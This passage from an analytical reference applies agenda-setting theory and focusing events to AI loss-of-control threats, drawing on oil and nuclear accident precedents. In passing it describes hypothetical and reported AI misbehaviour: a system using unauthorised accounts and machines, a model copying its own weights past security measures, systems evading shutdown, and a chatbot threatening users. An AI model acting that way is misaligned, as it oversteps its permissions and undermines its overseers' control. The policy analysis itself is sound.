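# Focusing Events and Agenda-Setting Theory Applied to Autonomous AI Threats

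## How problems reach government agendas, and why autonomous AI is a hard case

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get serious attention from government and others do not. Ministers, legislators and officials can work on only a few matters at once, and more problems always deserve their time than they can take up. Political scientists try to explain why a government takes up one problem this year and leaves another, perhaps a worse one, alone for decades. Part of their explanation is the focusing event, a sudden, relatively rare event that causes or reveals harm and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. After an earthquake or a nuclear accident, a problem that specialists had raised for years without success can reach the top of the agenda in a day.

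Most of this research concerns harms that have already happened. Some AI systems now carry out long tasks on computers with little human direction, and they might, alone or together, act beyond their operators' control. No such failure has yet caused a disaster, so governments that want to prepare for one have to do so without the kind of event that usually moves them to act.

### Three streams and a window

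The usual starting point is the multiple streams framework, which the political scientist John Kingdon set out in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), which describes organisations where problems, solutions, people and occasions for decision exist more or less independently and combine in ways that are hard to predict. He applied the model to national government and sorted its elements into three streams, which Signé (2026) describes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to address. In the policy stream, specialists revise proposals until a few survive as workable, affordable and acceptable to the values of those in power. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group pressure and the national mood.

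The streams develop mostly independently. Specialists may finish a good proposal years before anyone in power sees the need for it, or a government may be desperate to act when no proposal is ready. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics come together and change becomes possible. A disaster or an election can open one. Change still depends on what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that works to attach a solution to a problem while the window is open. Lobbyists and campaigners do this in public, while analysts and academics often do it out of public view.

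An issue that reaches the agenda may still go no further. Herweg and colleagues (2015), whose model Signé recounts, distinguish an agenda window from a later decision window. In the first, policy entrepreneurs match a problem to a solution and produce a proposal. In the second, that proposal needs enough party support to pass and must get past anyone who can veto it.

Kingdon identified indicators, feedback and focusing events as the three ways officials come to notice a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement, such as a case count or a test score, that shows a problem growing without any single dramatic event, and feedback as what officials learn from evaluating programmes that are already running. Kingdon thought that indicators and feedback were often too weak by themselves, and that problems "need a little push".

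For preparedness, the difference between an indicator and an event matters because an indicator can change before the main harm arrives. DeLeo and colleagues point to emerging diseases, where slowly mounting case counts have given governments time for anticipatory policymaking, meaning action on a harm that is projected but has not yet happened. They also doubt that indicators and events are separate kinds of thing, and place them on a continuum, because indicators that mount within weeks can take over the agenda much as an earthquake does.

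### Birkland's five conditions

Kingdon's own notion of a focusing event was loose. It took in crises and disasters, but also a powerful symbol that catches on, or something that happened to a policymaker personally. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, his 1997 book on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, replaced this with a definition that a researcher could check against a case. It runs to one long sentence, which breaks up into five conditions:

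1. The event is sudden.
2. It is relatively rare.
3. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.
4. The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable place or "community of interest".
5. Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously".

DeLeo and colleagues compared COVID-19 with the same definition and found a poor fit, but they treated the first two conditions, suddenness and rarity, as one. Separating them is useful for software, which can fail both suddenly and often.

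Birkland called an event with these features a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know in advance how much attention it will draw. Most disasters bring a burst of negative news coverage and some speeches. DeLeo and colleagues use the term "agenda change" only when an event leads government to explore possible actions on the failure it exposed.

Researchers only partly understand why some events get that far and others do not. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) used natural disasters and industrial accidents to show that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their policy field. It also found that organised groups often work to widen interest in an event or to contain it, so the make-up of the community around a hazard affects what follows. If a hazard has no organised community, nobody keeps attention on it after news coverage ends.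 Signé, summarising this work, adds two further influences, which are the level of public interest before the event and how clear its causes and harms are.

Other findings give further reason to doubt that a single event will change policy. O'Donovan (2017), cited by DeLeo and colleagues, found that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates rather than after one-off events. School shootings in the United States reliably reach the agenda but seldom change policy, because the issue is bitterly contested and each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopaedia article on focusing events, still describes the concept as underdeveloped, with few researchers studying how such events work.

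Rival theories define the triggering event more broadly. Scholars of punctuated equilibrium, a theory described below, have counted court rulings, and the Advocacy Coalition Framework, which explains policy through competing alliances of actors with shared beliefs, counts recessions and shifts in public opinion. An alarming private demonstration of an AI model to a senator might qualify under definitions like these or Kingdon's, but not under Birkland's, because the public would not know about it. Birkland's narrower definition is better for judging AI cases. Under the broad ones, an analyst can label almost anything a focusing event once attention has followed it, which makes the claim that focusing events cause attention true almost by definition.

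### Long quiet, short attention and the argument over blame

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory (1993) seeks to explain why most policy fields hardly change for long periods. It attributes this stability to policy monopolies, arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. Change comes in bursts, when new actors gain access or when policy entrepreneurs move the issue to a friendlier forum, for example from a legislature to a court. On this theory, years of official silence about a threat are weak evidence that the silence will continue the next year. Emergency planning plausibly has such a monopoly, since a small circle of departments keeps a settled list of hazards, but this is an inference and not a finding of Baumgartner and Jones.

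Attention to a problem tends not to last. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem leaps into prominence, stays there briefly and then fades while "still largely unresolved". *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists the cycle's five stages: a pre-problem state, in which the condition exists but few people care; alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm; a growing sense of what significant progress would cost; a gradual decline of interest; and a post-problem state.

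The same 1985 article makes the cycle less discouraging by reporting that organisational activity on an issue peaked during or immediately after the peak of public concern. An office, a budget or a plan may therefore remain after public interest fades, in which case what a government sets up during the weeks of alarm matters more than how long the alarm lasts. DeLeo and colleagues draw a similar contrast between Downs and Birkland, who holds that an event can produce lasting institutional change. Their examples include aviation security, which changed worldwide after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

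Deborah Stone, a political scientist, studied a different part of the process, the stories people tell about what caused a harm. *Developing Causal Stories*, a college textbook chapter, lists her four types of cause. An accidental cause is fate or luck, as with a hurricane, and nobody is at fault. An intentional cause is a person or group that knowingly did harm, such as a company that chose profit over controlling its pollution. An inadvertent cause is a purposeful action with an unintended result, and this type includes carelessness and negligence. A mechanical cause is a thing with no will of its own, such as a machine, that does harm by working as people set it up to work.

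These stories affect who must act. DeLeo and colleagues note that if officials can persuade people that a disaster was unforeseeable, they shift its cause from human failing towards chance and escape much of the blame for not preventing it. Their opponents have good reason to attribute it to negligence. This dispute is shorter when the cause is clear, but it can last as long as the public is paying attention when the cause is obscure.

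### Loss of control and the preparedness agenda

Loss of control occurs when one or more AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is costly or impossible. Other definitions include different cases. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from research papers, laws and expert statements and found no agreed one. Much of the disagreement is about whether control must be lost permanently. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 expert statement on research priorities, covers systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", while the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible.

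A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader. One of its several alternative criteria is that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators". Read literally, that would include many ordinary software faults.

Stix and colleagues respond by grading events on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how difficult the harm is to stop. The mildest degree, deviation, causes some harm or inconvenience, but its cost falls below the threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events in its Strategic National Risk Assessment. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. A loss of control that is difficult or impossible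 to reverse corresponds roughly to the bounded and strict degrees. A deviation that exposes a dangerous failure but does little lasting harm is better described as a near miss.

The preparedness agenda is the set of threats for which a government assesses risk, writes plans, assigns responsibility and runs exercises. It is far smaller than the general political agenda, and a threat can fill newspapers and committee rooms without ever reaching it. A three-step scale, which is this reference's own and comes from no published theory, records how far a threat has got:

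- **Discussed:** officials or legislators talk about the threat, in speeches, hearings, reports or bills.
- **Assessed:** the government includes the threat in an official risk assessment.
- **Planned for:** the government has a plan for the threat, with a named lead.

The steps measure official preparation, not how dangerous a threat is. They need to be applied strictly, because AI laws can appear to do more than they do. Stix and colleagues list three texts from 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. The EU's Code of Practice classes it as a systemic risk that companies should assess and mitigate. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are. All three count as discussion, because the first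 two leave assessment to the companies, and the bill would move the threat up a step only if Congress passed it and the department then carried out the evaluation.

### An unauthorised AI action against the five conditions

In a hypothetical case, a company sets an AI system to a long computing task, and partway through, the system begins using accounts and machines that nobody authorised it to use. Engineers notice later, when they read the logs, and shut it down. Nobody is hurt. The case would interest any AI safety specialist, but it fits most of Birkland's conditions poorly.

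It is doubtful that autonomous AI threats are sudden, because the danger accumulates. Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to give AI systems wider permissions and more consequential work until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability". A catalyst, either a malfunction or a system whose aims diverge from those of its operators, could then cause loss of control. The catalyst may be abrupt, but the build-up takes a long time and has no specific date for reporters to cover. Even an abrupt incident may become public slowly, as investigators work out over weeks what the system did. Birkland made a comparable point in 2006 about public health, where problems "become known slowly" as indicators accumulate.

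How rare escapes from control are depends on the definition. If any system that departs from its instructions has escaped control, as a literal reading of the Hawley–Blumenthal text implies, then escapes are common and the tenth report will get less notice than the first. If a system has escaped only when there is no clear way to regain control, escapes are so rare that there may be no usable example before a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues worry particularly about the first possibility. They warn of "crying wolf", where people apply the label to incidents that fall short of it and the public comes to see the whole threat as speculative.

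The harm condition is the easiest to meet, since revealing a possible future harm is enough. But a near miss reveals a harm only to people who accept a chain of inference from what happened to what might happen next, and that chain runs through the cause. Here Stone's types are useful, because the hypothetical incident supports all of them:

| Story about the cause | What people would say about the incident | Who would probably take it up |
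|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A bug of the kind that all software has | Nobody outside the company |
| Inadvertent | The company was careless about permissions and monitoring | Regulators and courts |
| Intentional | A person directed the system, or the company knowingly took the risk | Police, security agencies, prosecutors |
| Mechanical | The system did what its training had rewarded | Engineers and standards bodies |

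None of the explanations in these rows would naturally make the problem a matter for emergency planners. The explanation that would is that the system pursued an aim nobody gave it and could do so again with more at stake. It has no obvious place among the four types, because in Stone's scheme only people have purposes. Stix and colleagues would reply that even a plain malfunction in a powerful system can lead to loss of control. That is a fair point about the risk, but a public used to software crashes may well accept the explanation in the first row.

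The condition that harm be concentrated in one place is also hard to apply to autonomous AI. A flood affects a defined area, and the people who live there have a representative in the legislature. An AI system working through networks can do small harms to many account-holders in several countries at once, and they have no reason to know of one another. Birkland's definition also covers communities of interest, so an attack on one hospital group or one firm's customers could qualify. But the more the harm is concentrated on a single company, the easier it is for that company and the AI developer to deal with the matter privately.

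The hypothetical case does not meet the last condition, simultaneous knowledge, at all. The developer knows first because it holds the logs. The owner of the affected machines may know next. Reporting laws help officials, but when a developer reports a critical safety incident to a state agency, officials still learn of it before the public does. The order matters because whoever learns first has time to prepare an account of the cause. Khanal and colleagues (2025), whose argument Signé summarises, describe large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that can promote some problems over others and pay for lobbying and research. In an AI incident, such a company might also hold most of the evidence.

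An AI incident could still meet the test, but it would have to be visible from its first hours, hurt an identifiable group and have a cause that outsiders could establish quickly. Writers who expect a "warning shot", an AI-caused event short of catastrophe that makes people take larger risks seriously, are in effect counting on roughly this kind of incident. The technology doesn't rule one out, but ordinary incidents will probably look more like the hypothetical one, and a government that waits for a focusing event that meets the test may overlook many informative near misses.

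### What US federal documents contained before 2021

The political scientist Daniel Schiff provides a baseline for AI in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023). He analysed 63 documents, published between 2016 and 2020, that the US federal government had selected as its key strategic documents on AI. He coded individual paragraphs across about 2,300 pages for problems, solutions, indicators and focusing events. He sorted the events into a "traditional" family (geopolitical and military developments, technical advances, games, adoption by industry and government, and expert concerns) and a "transformative" family (protests, and scandals and disasters).

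Schiff's summary reports "minimal attention" to focusing events that emphasise social and ethical concerns. He counted 274 mentions of focusing events, and nearly 96 per cent were traditional. Forty of the 63 documents contained at least one traditional event, while only ten contained a protest, scandal or disaster. Of 294 mentions of indicators, 84 per cent were also traditional. Federal AI policy in those years did respond to events, but these were mostly a rival country's progress or a new technical feat, and hardly ever harm caused by an AI system.

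AI had already caused harm, but Schiff found very few mentions in the documents of scandals over biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, sexism in hiring algorithms or crashes of self-driving cars. Public warnings about AI from well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the closest thing in that period to the loss-of-control argument, were also almost absent. The most frequent "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. Schiff grouped value alignment, which concerns whether AI systems act in accordance with human values, with fairness, inequality, human rights and vulnerable populations, and the five together made up about 16 per cent of the problems he coded.

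Part of his explanation draws on Kingdon's policy stream. Sweeping proposals, such as strict precautionary regulation, may have gone beyond what US policymakers would accept, and some narrower ones lacked a workable method. In 2019 the Department of Commerce and its standards agency reported broad agreement that AI standards should consider ethics, but also doubt about whether the science needed to write such standards existed yet. Even if a dramatic AI accident had happened in those years, few finished proposals would have been available.

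The study has several limits. Schiff did all the coding himself, with no second reader to check it. His working definition of a focusing event is broader than Birkland's and includes developments that are neither sudden nor local, so far fewer of the 274 mentions would meet the five conditions. Nearly all the documents come from the executive branch, and he acknowledges that scandals may have influenced legislators or public opinion without appearing in agency reports. In later work on Congress, which Signé describes, he found that public attention to AI on social media led policymakers' attention to the subject when people were discussing AI's economic side, but not when they were discussing its ethics.

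## Oil and nuclear accidents, and the hope that an AI accident will do the same

Schiff found almost no trace of harm caused by AI in the federal documents studied. One explanation is that the harms were too small, and that a serious accident would change AI policy as certain oil spills and reactor failures changed policy for their industries. The best evidence for this view comes from three accidents, each followed within about a year and a half by a change in law or official practice. In each case, though, people had done much of the work behind the change before the accident.

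### Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The spill closely fits Birkland's five conditions. The grounding was sudden, and tanker spills of that size were rare in American waters. The harm was concentrated on one stretch of coast and its fishing towns, and members of Congress and the public saw the oiled birds and sea otters on television at the same time.

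Congress had been trying to pass a general law on oil spills for more than a decade. Bills failed repeatedly over questions such as whether federal law should override state liability rules, some of which were stricter. In 1986 Congress created a trust fund for clean-up costs but did not authorize the government to use it. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with overcoming this "lengthy legislative deadlock". The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, with no votes against the final version in either chamber. It let the government use the fund, left state liability rules in place, required double hulls on new tankers, and required the owners of tankers and terminals to plan for a worst-case spill.

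The spill created the pressure to settle arguments that specialists had understood for years. The United States had already drawn up a national plan for oil spills in 1968, after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* broke up off the English coast the year before. Oil spills had therefore reached the last step of the scale, "planned for", and the accident led Congress to strengthen a plan that had failed.

### Three Mile Island

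Ten years earlier, on 28 March 1979, a cooling malfunction, made worse by mechanical failures and operators' mistakes, caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Almost no radiation escaped and nobody died, so physically it was a near miss, but it was still a public crisis. Officials contradicted one another, and around 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before, so the news fitted a story many people already knew.

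President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. After the commission reported, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, reformed operator training, emergency planning and human factors engineering (designing controls and procedures around what operators can notice and do). In December 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and shared the results among its members so that poor performers came under pressure from their peers. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the early 1980s, although orders had been falling before the accident.

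Much of the emergency planning required after the Three Mile Island accident had already been proposed. In December 1978 a task force from the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended that authorities prepare for emergencies within about ten miles of a reactor, where people might breathe in radioactive material, and within about fifty miles, where it might get into food and water. In 1980 the NRC made adequate plans for these zones a requirement for nuclear plants. By then Carter had given the newly created Federal Emergency Management Agency the lead for planning outside plant grounds.

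This is the most encouraging of the three cases for anyone who wants governments to plan for AI loss of control, because an accident that did almost no physical harm led to a much stronger plan for the threat and a named federal lead. But the NRC already existed and had legal power over every commercial reactor, and an organised anti-nuclear movement was ready to keep attention on the subject. The danger also came from a known place. Residents knew how far they lived from the plant, and for several days nobody could tell them how the accident would end.

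The accident drew interest abroad but did not lead to a treaty. The US State Department passed NRC reports to other governments, and France and the Netherlands sent observers. Because no harm had crossed a border, governments attributed the accident to American failings that Americans could correct. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is affiliated with the United Nations, reassessed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending expert teams to review plants whose governments invited them. In the mid-1980s it also published nonbinding guidelines on how states should notify one another of a nuclear accident and help one another afterward.

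### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, an explosion at reactor 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive material as far as Scandinavia and Germany. Soviet authorities moved about 116,000 people out of the area at first, and some 210,000 more in later years. The accident was sudden, rare and plainly harmful, but officials and the public did not learn of it at the same time. Moscow admitted it only under pressure from Sweden, where workers at the Forsmark plant had noticed abnormal radiation on 28 April. The Soviet government gave a full account in late August, at a meeting in Vienna.

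Governments had adopted two conventions through the IAEA by late September, five months after the explosion. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects may cross a border, and the other sets out how states ask for and give help. The concealment had shown why a duty to notify was needed. This matters for AI incidents because the developer usually knows about them first. Late disclosure makes an event less likely to prompt new policy, but if outsiders discover the concealment, it can become part of the case for a reporting rule.

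The speed owed a great deal to the IAEA, which had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers on the same staff. Guidelines written in the years after Three Mile Island gave them text to start from. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its Cold War opponents. Negotiations that start from nothing take far longer. Governments needed nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and even the Mine Ban Treaty, which campaigners and friendly governments pushed through unusually fast, took fourteen months.

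An established institution and a terrible accident do not guarantee binding rules. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear events, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. A likely reason is that no single gap in the rules stood out, as one had in 1986. The 1986 conventions were also limited, because they cover only what states do after an accident. States did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994.

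### How often disasters change policy

These three cases are famous because they changed something, so they cannot show how often accidents lead to change. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents is a better guide because it includes events that changed little. The results differed in good part because of who was organised around each hazard. Seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and better building standards. Hurricanes caused great damage but had no comparable community in Washington, and attention after them went mostly to relief. The oil and nuclear industries were organised and so were their critics, so an accident started a fight that kept the issue in view.

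AI now has campaigners, research institutes and a wealthy industry, which makes it more like oil or nuclear power than like hurricanes. But DeLeo and colleagues report that attention also depends partly on whether a problem falls within one policy area or spans several, and AI does worse on this count. An AI incident could fall to any of several agencies, as the rival stories about its cause suggest, and none would clearly be responsible for it.

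The widest statistical test of whether disasters drive reform is discouraging, because it found no association between the two. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, examined 85 countries that reported their progress under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN-coordinated programme for reducing disaster risk. Governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. The study compared the change in each country's scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the natural hazards it had suffered in the earlier period, measuring events, deaths, people affected and economic losses against the country's own long-term average. If disasters drove reform, countries with unusually bad years in the earlier period should have improved more than the rest.

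The relationship between disaster losses and changes in countries' policy scores was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, even after the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and type of hazard. Australia's deaths from floods and storms ran at nearly three times its long-term average and Canada's at less than half, yet neither country's score changed much. As a partial exception, policies on preparedness and on making disaster risk a national priority changed more after events with large economic losses than after events with smaller ones, though this depended on which years counted as normal.

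Governments scored themselves in this study, and average scores moved by a quarter of a point or less, so there was little change for a disaster to explain. A single important statute like the Oil Pollution Act might hardly show up in such a measure. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that harm automatically produces better policy.

Greater harm may even make policy worse. In *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) built a mathematical model in which a climate disaster has two opposing effects. Voters treat the disaster as evidence about the climate and give it more weight than it deserves, so they want more climate action. The disaster also destroys output, which leaves less money and makes each further step more expensive. This second effect is stronger when the severity of the disaster and the economy's dependence on physical capital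 outweigh politicians' patience, the effectiveness of the available measures and the shift in voters' beliefs. In the model, a moderate disaster may prompt more action, while a severe one can reduce action even as public demand for it rises.

Galanis and colleagues say this directly contradicts the usual view of focusing events. Their result is theoretical and concerns climate policy, and the cost mechanism only partly applies to AI. Rules on testing and monitoring AI systems would cost much less than rebuilding a coastline. But a government dealing with an expensive AI accident might well decide that it couldn't afford to slow down one of its few growing industries.

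O'Donovan's finding that policy windows open through accumulated experience offers more hope to people who want change. DeLeo and colleagues add that events in nearby jurisdictions can also influence policy during a brief window. In another 2017 study, *Policy Failure and Policy Learning*, O'Donovan compared three American towns that tornadoes had devastated: Greensburg, Kansas, in 2007; Joplin, Missouri, in 2011; and Moore, Oklahoma, in 2013. What the towns learned depended on their earlier experience of the problem and their capacity to learn. Moore, which had suffered another violent tornado in 1999, adopted new building codes in 2014 that it described as the first in the nation.

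School shootings in the United States recur without changing much policy, which shows that repeated events are not enough to produce reform. Repeated experience seems to help where people broadly agree on what went wrong, as in Moore, where residents did not dispute that wind had destroyed the houses.

Even when a law follows an accident, it may change little. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is not evidence of learning, because many simply send more money to existing institutions and programmes. They distinguish instrumental learning, about whether the government's tools work, from social learning, about how people understand the problem and its causes. A government could respond to an AI accident by giving its cybersecurity agency a larger budget without asking whether the AI system's behaviour was a new kind of problem.

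A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network (2013), an association of American researchers, describes five paths that governments take after a disaster. Only one leads from a thorough investigation to real change. On another, useful recommendations get lost in bureaucratic delay. The other three, which the author considers quite common, involve no considered action based on an informative investigation. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of emergency management, supports this, finding that after-action reports have identified the same failures for decades. Repeated disasters have not solved one of the most persistent, the lack of a clear command structure in large incidents, even though it is not a technical problem.

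### The case for a warning shot

People who hope for a warning shot in effect want an AI version of Three Mile Island. The record above is enough to reject the simplest form of their argument, which is that a small disaster will come first and governments will then act. Few careful writers defend that form, and a more modest version is stronger.

The hope starts from the fact that loss of control is abstract and sounds like science fiction, so busy officials can always put it off. A concrete event makes loss of control easier to imagine. The event also creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone has seen it and knows that everyone else has, so a politician who raises the subject no longer looks eccentric. If many voters already distrust AI companies and would accept stricter rules, but care more about other things, a shock only has to move AI up their list of priorities, which is much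 easier than changing their beliefs.

Some AI failures might also need little explanation. Suppose a developer caught a model defeating security measures to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) out of the company's servers. That would be evidence of a dangerous ability and of an aim that nobody had given the model, and it would be hard to explain as a software bug.

A shock can also make governments think about worse events than the one that occurred. After the hijacked-aircraft attacks of September 11, 2001, senior US officials worried a great deal about terrorists with biological or chemical weapons. A limited AI accident could similarly lead governments to plan for a catastrophic one. Disease outbreaks seem to have this effect less often, and it is unclear which pattern AI would follow.

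The three accidents support parts of this argument. Three Mile Island shows that an accident can change policy while doing little damage, and *Exxon Valdez* shows that one can end a long deadlock. But people could trace the oil to a ship and the fallout to a reactor, while the evidence in an AI accident may consist of logs that only the developer holds. Institutions were also ready to act after the earlier accidents. AI has national safety institutes and international summits, but no equivalent of the IAEA, which already had technical staff, treaty lawyers and rival powers as members. It is therefore easier to imagine an AI accident leading to new domestic rules and perhaps an industry body, as Three Mile Island did, than to a pair of treaties in five months, as Chernobyl did.

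A bigger problem for the argument is that governments already had responsible agencies and some kind of plan for oil spills and reactor accidents before the three accidents. Loss of control has appeared in laws and bills, but these mostly leave the work to companies, so an AI accident would also have to create a place for the threat within government.

### Circular definitions and convenient explanations

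Some critics think the concept of a warning shot is faulty, because an event counts as one only if it convinces people of a larger danger. If it doesn't, they call it a bug, or a disaster if the harm is great. So someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot has promised only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Near misses are especially open to this problem, because the same facts support opposite conclusions. Some people conclude from the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War that the world was lucky, while others note that no war followed and conclude that the safeguards worked.

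Birkland's definition avoids this objection because an event can meet it without affecting the agenda. Advocates of warning shots could likewise describe a specific event in advance and ask officials to agree that it would require a response. The agreement would not be binding, but officials who had agreed would find it harder to dismiss the event afterwards.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting, and his colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their estimates. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1 per cent. They said they would raise it to about 1 per cent if evaluators found a system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25 per cent after a series of escalating accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

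This does not prove that no warning would be enough. People who expect governments to react strongly to such accidents could reasonably think that the reaction would lower the remaining risk. They would then have given a low figure because they were confident that warning shots work. The figures also come from a small group answering hypothetical questions about extinction, and a minister might order a contingency plan over a much less serious threat.

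The more practical worry is that observers explain events away. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. A few observers saw an early sign of something serious, but many more found it funny because the chatbot couldn't carry out its threats. Microsoft restricted the chatbot's behaviour. Early failures will tend to look incompetent, because a competent system that failed in the same way would have done real harm.

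Large harms can be obscure too. Suppose an AI system that manages intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients across many hospitals. The news would come out one hospital at a time, with one blaming a power failure and another a faulty update. Lawyers would suggest whatever cause best protected their clients. By the time investigators found the common factor, many people would have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story.

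In the essay *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht makes the same point about the two catastrophes that safety advocates mention most, cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. An AI-enabled cyberattack may look like the work of an unusually skilled gang, and a government would probably respond with better firewalls and rules for infrastructure companies. The origin of a pathogen can take years to investigate, as it did with COVID-19. Leicht argues that the policy window opens when the harm happens and may close before anyone discovers that AI was involved.

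Leicht also argues that near misses get little political attention. Three Mile Island is a clear counterexample, and he was writing before the AI agent incidents of 2026 made national news, beginning with the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His point about attribution is harder to answer, because at Three Mile Island everyone knew from the first day that the accident was nuclear.

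### The wrong response, and who is ready with it

An event might get attention and still lead to bad policy. Leicht's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built in response to German rearmament and finished in 1938. In 1940 the German army went around them through the Ardennes. He expects the first big AI scandal to concern something comparatively ordinary, such as a deepfake that causes a stock market panic, partly because developers work hardest to prevent the worst harms. The scandal would bring new participants with their own priorities into the policy debate, and any laws that followed would address the problem in the headlines.

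The Iraq war shows that a shock can help a policy it has little to do with. From 1997 the Project for the New American Century, a Washington think tank, argued for removing Saddam Hussein. George W. Bush criticized nation-building in his presidential campaign, and his senior officials disagreed about foreign policy. The September 11 attacks had no established connection to Iraq, but they greatly strengthened the officials who already wanted to confront it. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

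People who think warning shots help often reply that policy windows are real and that those who have prepared can use them. The Iraq war is evidence for this, but also a reason for discomfort, because the people who had prepared were the war's advocates. Preparation determines whose proposal a government picks up, but it does not make the proposal good, and a proposal that nobody has criticised in calmer times may be worse than none.

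The ozone hole is a better example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Industry resisted regulation for about a decade. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 gave the problem a dramatic image, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. The UN Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont came to support controls because it saw the prospect of profitable substitutes. Scientists found the ozone hole through measurement, and it mattered without a deadly accident. A comparable discovery about AI would need the same groundwork to lead to regulation, including a remedy that at least some of the companies would accept.

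Some campaigners find the subject distasteful because hoping for a warning shot comes close to hoping that people will be hurt. The practical reply is to talk about windows of opportunity, which need not involve injury, such as the one that the release of ChatGPT opened in 2022. Much of the work would be the same whether change came through a shock or slow persuasion, but people who expect a window might write plans in advance, hold some proposals back until it opens, and protect their credibility by not calling every malfunction a catastrophe.

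An accident can also improve safety without any political response. Everyone already wants aircraft to be safe, but investigators still reconstruct crashes in detail so that engineers can prevent the same failure from happening again. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the investigating board's report led NASA to require much closer inspection of heat shields, which the Scholars Strategy Network cites as an example of real learning. A well-documented AI incident could be equally useful to engineers even if no legislator heard of it, but someone would need access to the logs and the authority to publish what they find. Leicht similarly recommends that policy organisations invest in identifying AI's role in a harm quickly, while people are still paying attention.

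The remaining disagreement is about whether the effects of small events add up. Leicht thinks the first shock matters most, because afterwards politicians have taken positions and laws have been passed. The nuclear record suggests that later responses can build on earlier ones. Three Mile Island led to an American industry body and voluntary international guidelines. After Chernobyl, the guidelines fed into the conventions and the industry body became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. American gun politics fits Leicht's account much better. Responses to early AI incidents could build on one another, as they did after the nuclear accidents, if governments treat the incidents mainly as technical failures and investigate them. But if the incidents become a test of party loyalty, later and clearer ones may change very few minds.

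## Pandemic influenza and asteroid impacts: preparing before a disaster

Governments sometimes plan for a catastrophe before one happens. The United States published a national strategy for pandemic influenza in 2005, more than a generation after the pandemic of 1968, and one for asteroid impacts in 2016, although no asteroid has destroyed a city in modern times. Both threats reached the last step of the scale, "planned for". Both appear beside AI in the risk assessment that RAND, a research organisation, wrote for the federal government under a 2022 law. In each case, the government was persuaded in large part by measurements, so these are the closest precedents for using tests of AI systems to persuade a government to prepare.

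### Bird flu and the strategy of 2005

In 1997 the H5N1 strain of bird influenza infected 18 people in Hong Kong and killed six. Health officials contained it, but it reappeared in late 2003. By November 2005 it had infected more than 120 people in Thailand, Cambodia, Vietnam and Indonesia and killed more than 60. Most patients had handled infected birds. The virus did not spread easily between people, and nobody had found it in the United States, even in birds.

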